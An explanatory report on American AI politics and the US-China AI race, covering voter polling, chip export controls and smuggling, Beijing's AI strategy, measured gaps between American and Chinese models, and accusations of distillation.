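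Neither party had won voters' trust on AI. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3 which party was better at handling it. Twenty percent chose Republicans and 19 percent Democrats, while 33 percent said neither and 24 percent said the two were about the same. Both parties scored lower on AI than on any other issue in the survey. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party.

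Fox News (2026) got a very different result in April, when 51 percent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. That leaves only about 3 percent for "neither", so many voters who chose a party probably had only a weak preference.

Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that spring that he hadn't seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety. He expected AI to affect the midterms mainly through energy prices, which voters partly blamed on data centres. He thought talk of a race with China might make data centres "more palatable" to Republicans. But he said voters had heard a similar argument for accepting higher energy prices during the war in Iran, and "by and large aren't buying that".

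By early October, data centres had become a prominent issue in major races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. They interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A teacher in Utah wanted more protection for children, and did not accept that the United States had to do something just because China was doing it.

Campaign money gave politicians a reason not to side fully with worried voters. Darrell West of Brookings told NOTUS that the AI industry was putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the election, and that this affected members of Congress. That spending may help explain why some Democrats disliked being labelled critical of AI.

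### Why presidents have so much freedom on chips

Both parties say they want to beat China, so a voter who cares about it has no obvious reason to prefer either one. Their leaders differ over how to do it, but arguments over licensing H200 chip exports are hard to follow, and a third of the public doesn't know which country is ahead. Voters can't easily punish a president for losing the lead if they can't tell whether he has lost it. Chip companies, officials and congressional committees follow changes in the rules closely because those changes affect their revenue or power.

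This gives presidents a lot of freedom on exports. Biden could restrict chips and Trump could sell some of them again, each saying his policy would help win the race, without much risk of losing votes. The main pressure on Trump came from Congress, where it was slow to produce results. In June 2026 Jim Banks and Brian Mast noted that their chip bills had broad bipartisan support but had not become law. Mast blamed members' fear of new legislation and poor understanding of AI, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Members probably also risked little by waiting, since few voters were asking for the bills.

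Presidents have much less freedom when voters can see what the race costs them. In the September AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Opinion on data centres shows the pattern more clearly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people supported building a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

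## Is the race real, and have the chip controls worked?

American politicians argue about how to win the AI race but rarely about whether China is in one. There is little evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI, but Chinese companies are plainly competing with American ones to make the best models. Most estimates from 2026 put the Chinese companies three to nine months behind. Chip controls have left China short of computing power, but nobody has shown how much closer its models would be to American ones without the controls.

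### What does Beijing want from AI?

China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government wants companies to use AI throughout the economy, much as it urged them to use the internet a decade earlier. Its most urgent concerns are growth and an ageing population. The only pledge on AGI in the latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, while American officials have been more inclined to compare it to nuclear weapons.

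Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the Communist Party usually approaches a technology by asking what it can do for the party's economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Beijing's actions fit that reading. A state project to build AGI on the American pattern would need to pool chips that now belong to many companies, and Transformer found no concerted move to do this.

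Investment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and putting AI into machines. But he attributes this focus to shortages as well as to Beijing's priorities, so we can infer little from low spending about what the companies would do with more money and chips.

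Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A government that took their advice would spend more on robots and less on giant data centres, and could be pursuing AGI without Americans recognising it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, draws the strongest conclusion. He describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He and Transformer's reporter worked on the same research paper, so their views shouldn't be treated as independent. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, and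 think China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

### Why Beijing's stated aims don't settle the question

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. So some of the people making China's best models want roughly what OpenAI wants, regardless of what officials put in their plans.

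A model can also be dangerous whatever its developer intended. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos would be useful to Chinese intelligence even if its developer had built it for office work. This is a good reason to keep advanced chips from China, but it doesn't support the further claim that a lead of a few months will decide the contest. That claim depends on AGI arriving soon.

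Beijing could change its plans, too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that China will be a formidable rival if the Communist Party "mobilizes in the race to AGI". According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, this could matter quickly because the quality of a model depends on how much computing power one project can use, and both countries spread theirs among many companies. When the group wrote, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. By pooling its companies' chips, China could have given one laboratory as much as OpenAI had.

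In the group's scenario, Beijing starts pooling chips in 2026. Transformer had seen no sign of this by spring that year. Beijing could keep the decision secret, but the data centres would be harder to hide.

### Could talk of a race start one?

If American leaders keep saying that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, Chinese leaders may come to believe them. Beijing might then pool its chips and speed up AI development, and Americans would treat this as proof that they had been right. Rendall and colleagues think China "may feel compelled" to race for this reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and Transformer warns that the idea could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

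China's published plans don't show that American talk of an AI race has changed Beijing's goals. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. China's Five-Year Plan came out more than a year later, almost eight months after Trump's AI Action Plan, and its language on AGI was still cautious.

Washington's actions probably matter more than its rhetoric. The chip controls gave Beijing a strong reason to become self-sufficient, and would have done so however Washington had described them. Gentler speeches would do little to reassure Beijing while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Rendall and colleagues point out, however, that selling H200s to China is odd for a government determined to race.

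Jake Sullivan, who oversaw Biden's controls, now worries about the race as well. At a Harvard forum in October 2026, he said the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom" on safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He didn't think China was ready to agree on the pace of development, but he expected the two governments to need some kind of diplomacy eventually.

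### How far behind are Chinese models?

Sullivan told the same audience that the United States was about six months ahead. In June, David Sacks had put the lead at six to nine months, as Moriarty reported. Both figures were judgments rather than measurements.

To measure the gap, researchers give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this method and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

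CAISI borrowed its scoring method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a more familiar scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

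DeepSeek's own results made its model look much better, about level with American models released two months earlier. The difference came from the choice of tests. On a published mathematics contest, V4 Pro got 97 percent and GPT-5.5 got 100 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they got 44 and 78 percent. Developers can train for a published test, sometimes by accident, because the questions and answers are online. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

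CAISI ran its tests in April 2026, before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other user interfaces, but it still trailed the best two American models on a broader index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its headline from the reaction to the release. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also overstated the result when he wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

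Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was closer. On December 3, 2026, it matched a score that an American model had first reached 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Estimates like this also depend on the day they are made. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. It will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. People can therefore get a smaller number by measuring just after a Chinese release, or a larger one by waiting.

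Other groups have measured the gap in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks into an index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is limited to hacking. All three cover open-weight models from any country, but the strongest of these have mostly been Chinese.

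| Estimate | When | Months behind | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | April 2026 | 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests in five fields, some of them unpublished |
| David Sacks | June 2026 | 6 to 9 | Judgment |
| AISI | 2026 | 4 to 7 | Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 | Length of tasks that models can complete |
| Jake Sullivan | October 2026 | About 6 | Judgment |
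| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | 4 on average | Index of many benchmarks |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index |

The gap has often been wider in hacking than in other skills. In a British and American test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, bases its estimate on tests of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Moonshot improved quickly. K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from 33 percent for K3, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training (The Next Web, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

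All the measured comparisons cover publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters most to people who expect AI to speed up its own development, because a company would use its best private model for that work. They care most about the gap between American and Chinese private models, which outsiders can't measure.

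### A small gap in models, a large one in chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates that China can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a likely range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for all the leading chip designers.

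ChinaTalk checked the estimate by adding up how much computing power Chinese AI services seem to need and got almost the same total, although the author admitted to a good deal of guesswork. Sullivan gave a higher figure at Harvard, saying that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. His 40 percent figure is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate unless the two use different baselines.

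China is furthest behind in making chips. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and that could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Fudan University found that Chinese-made chips were more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. This is compatible with Huawei's low output because Fudan's figure is a share of the Chinese market, which American controls and Beijing's own restrictions have kept small.

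Adoption is harder to compare, and China may be doing better there. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers in both countries took up open models at similar rates just after release, but use kept growing in China after it levelled off in the United States. American scientists engage with Chinese models about as often as Chinese scientists do, yet American patents hardly mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal caution hides some commercial use. These findings offer little evidence about adoption in factories and hospitals, where Chan thinks Beijing most wants AI.

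China is far behind in chips but close in models partly because American computing power is divided among several rival laboratories, as the AI Futures Project points out. Each further improvement in a model also takes several times as much computing power as the last, so having five times as many chips gives a smaller lead than it might seem. Followers can also learn from published research and from the leaders' models.

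### Did the controls keep chips out of China?

The controls kept most of the best chips out of China, but not Nvidia's chips in general. In 2024 Chinese buyers legally received roughly a million Nvidia processors, most of them weakened to meet the American limits, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year, about a fifth as many.

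Smugglers also supplied chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimated a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries often record the same trade differently. McGuire wants investigators to count the chips that reached data centres in Southeast Asia, which would be a better check.

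Smuggling on this scale means that the controls leaked badly, but also that Chinese companies couldn't get enough good chips any other way. They still seem short of chips. Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity in 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

### Why the effect on models is so hard to measure

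The size of the gap between American and Chinese models can't show whether the chip controls worked, because no one knows how good Chinese models would be if China had been free to buy any chip since 2022. If the gap shrinks, critics can say the controls failed, and supporters can say that China would otherwise have caught up completely.

Other things changed at the same time. ChatGPT appeared eight weeks after the first rule and set off an investment boom that was much larger in the United States. Chinese companies were short of capital as well as chips. The controls also kept changing, and for long periods they let China buy Nvidia chips that were only slightly worse than the banned ones. So even a perfect study of these years would measure the effect of controls with gaps, not of the ones their designers now say they wanted.

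Jin and colleagues come closest to a real test, though they studied how Chinese developers work, not how good their models are. They counted how often programmers "fork" language-model projects (copy the code to build on it). Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. The difference was greatest around the export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

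The comparison with American developers helps because it accounts for trends that affected both countries. But Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Chinese developers also had less access to the best closed American models, which gave them a separate reason to work with open ones.

The controls may have made Chinese laboratories more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's slowed-down H800 chips. But developers everywhere were cutting costs. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures that Jin and colleagues cite. Chinese laboratories would have become much more efficient even without the controls. American laboratories can also use the methods that Chinese ones publish.

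The controls probably make Chinese models worse than they would otherwise be. Chinese companies would be unlikely to risk buying smuggled chips if they had a good substitute, and Sullivan attributes the American lead mostly to chips, though he helped design the policy. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many months the controls add to that lead.

### How much did distillation help?

Training a model on a rival's answers, known as distillation, takes far less computing power than developing the same skills from scratch. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology,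 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

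Moonshot says K3's improvement came mainly from its own designs, including a new training method and a more efficient way to handle long texts. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. He thinks this disproves the claim that Chinese progress is all copying.

It disproves that extreme claim, but it is consistent with a good deal of copying. A company can invent its own architecture and still train the model on a rival's answers. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, and a rival's answers are especially useful at this later stage of training. Moonshot could also have collected those answers before the defences improved.

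The American evidence is no more conclusive. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so weak at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. But K3.1 Pro scored much higher three months later, so the weakness didn't last, and K3's developer may have worked on other skills first.

If distillation explains most of the narrowing, the chip controls may have worked as intended while China found a way around them. Supporters of the controls therefore have a reason to emphasise distillation, and Chinese companies have a reason to play it down. A company that distils still needs chips to train its model and many more to serve customers.

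### What each side predicted

| Who | What they expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's officials, 2022 | Withholding chips would keep the American lead as large as possible | A very large lead in chips, but only months in models |
| Critics of Biden's controls | China would build a stronger chip industry | Chinese chips gained much of the home market, but Huawei's output was still tiny next to Nvidia's |
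| David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, 2025 | Refusing to sell would help Huawei catch up, and selling would keep China dependent | Huawei hadn't caught up; Beijing discouraged purchases, and DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei's chips |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Selling chips would help China make more competitive models | Chinese models became more competitive before many of the newly licensed chips arrived |

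Biden's officials were right about chips. They were less successful at keeping Chinese models far behind, which some defenders of the controls hoped to do. The critics can say that a chip industry takes more than four years to build, and Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 depends on China still lacking good memory. If Chinese companies learn to mass-produce it, the critics' predictions will look much better.

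Sacks and Krishnan were right that Chinese companies would buy more from Huawei. So far, though, limited production has constrained Huawei more than a lack of customers.

Amodei's prediction hasn't had a fair test. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, a month before the first licensed H200s reached China, so those chips can't have contributed to K3's success. The first ones went to ByteDance and Tencent, and the models those two companies train next will be better evidence on the prediction.
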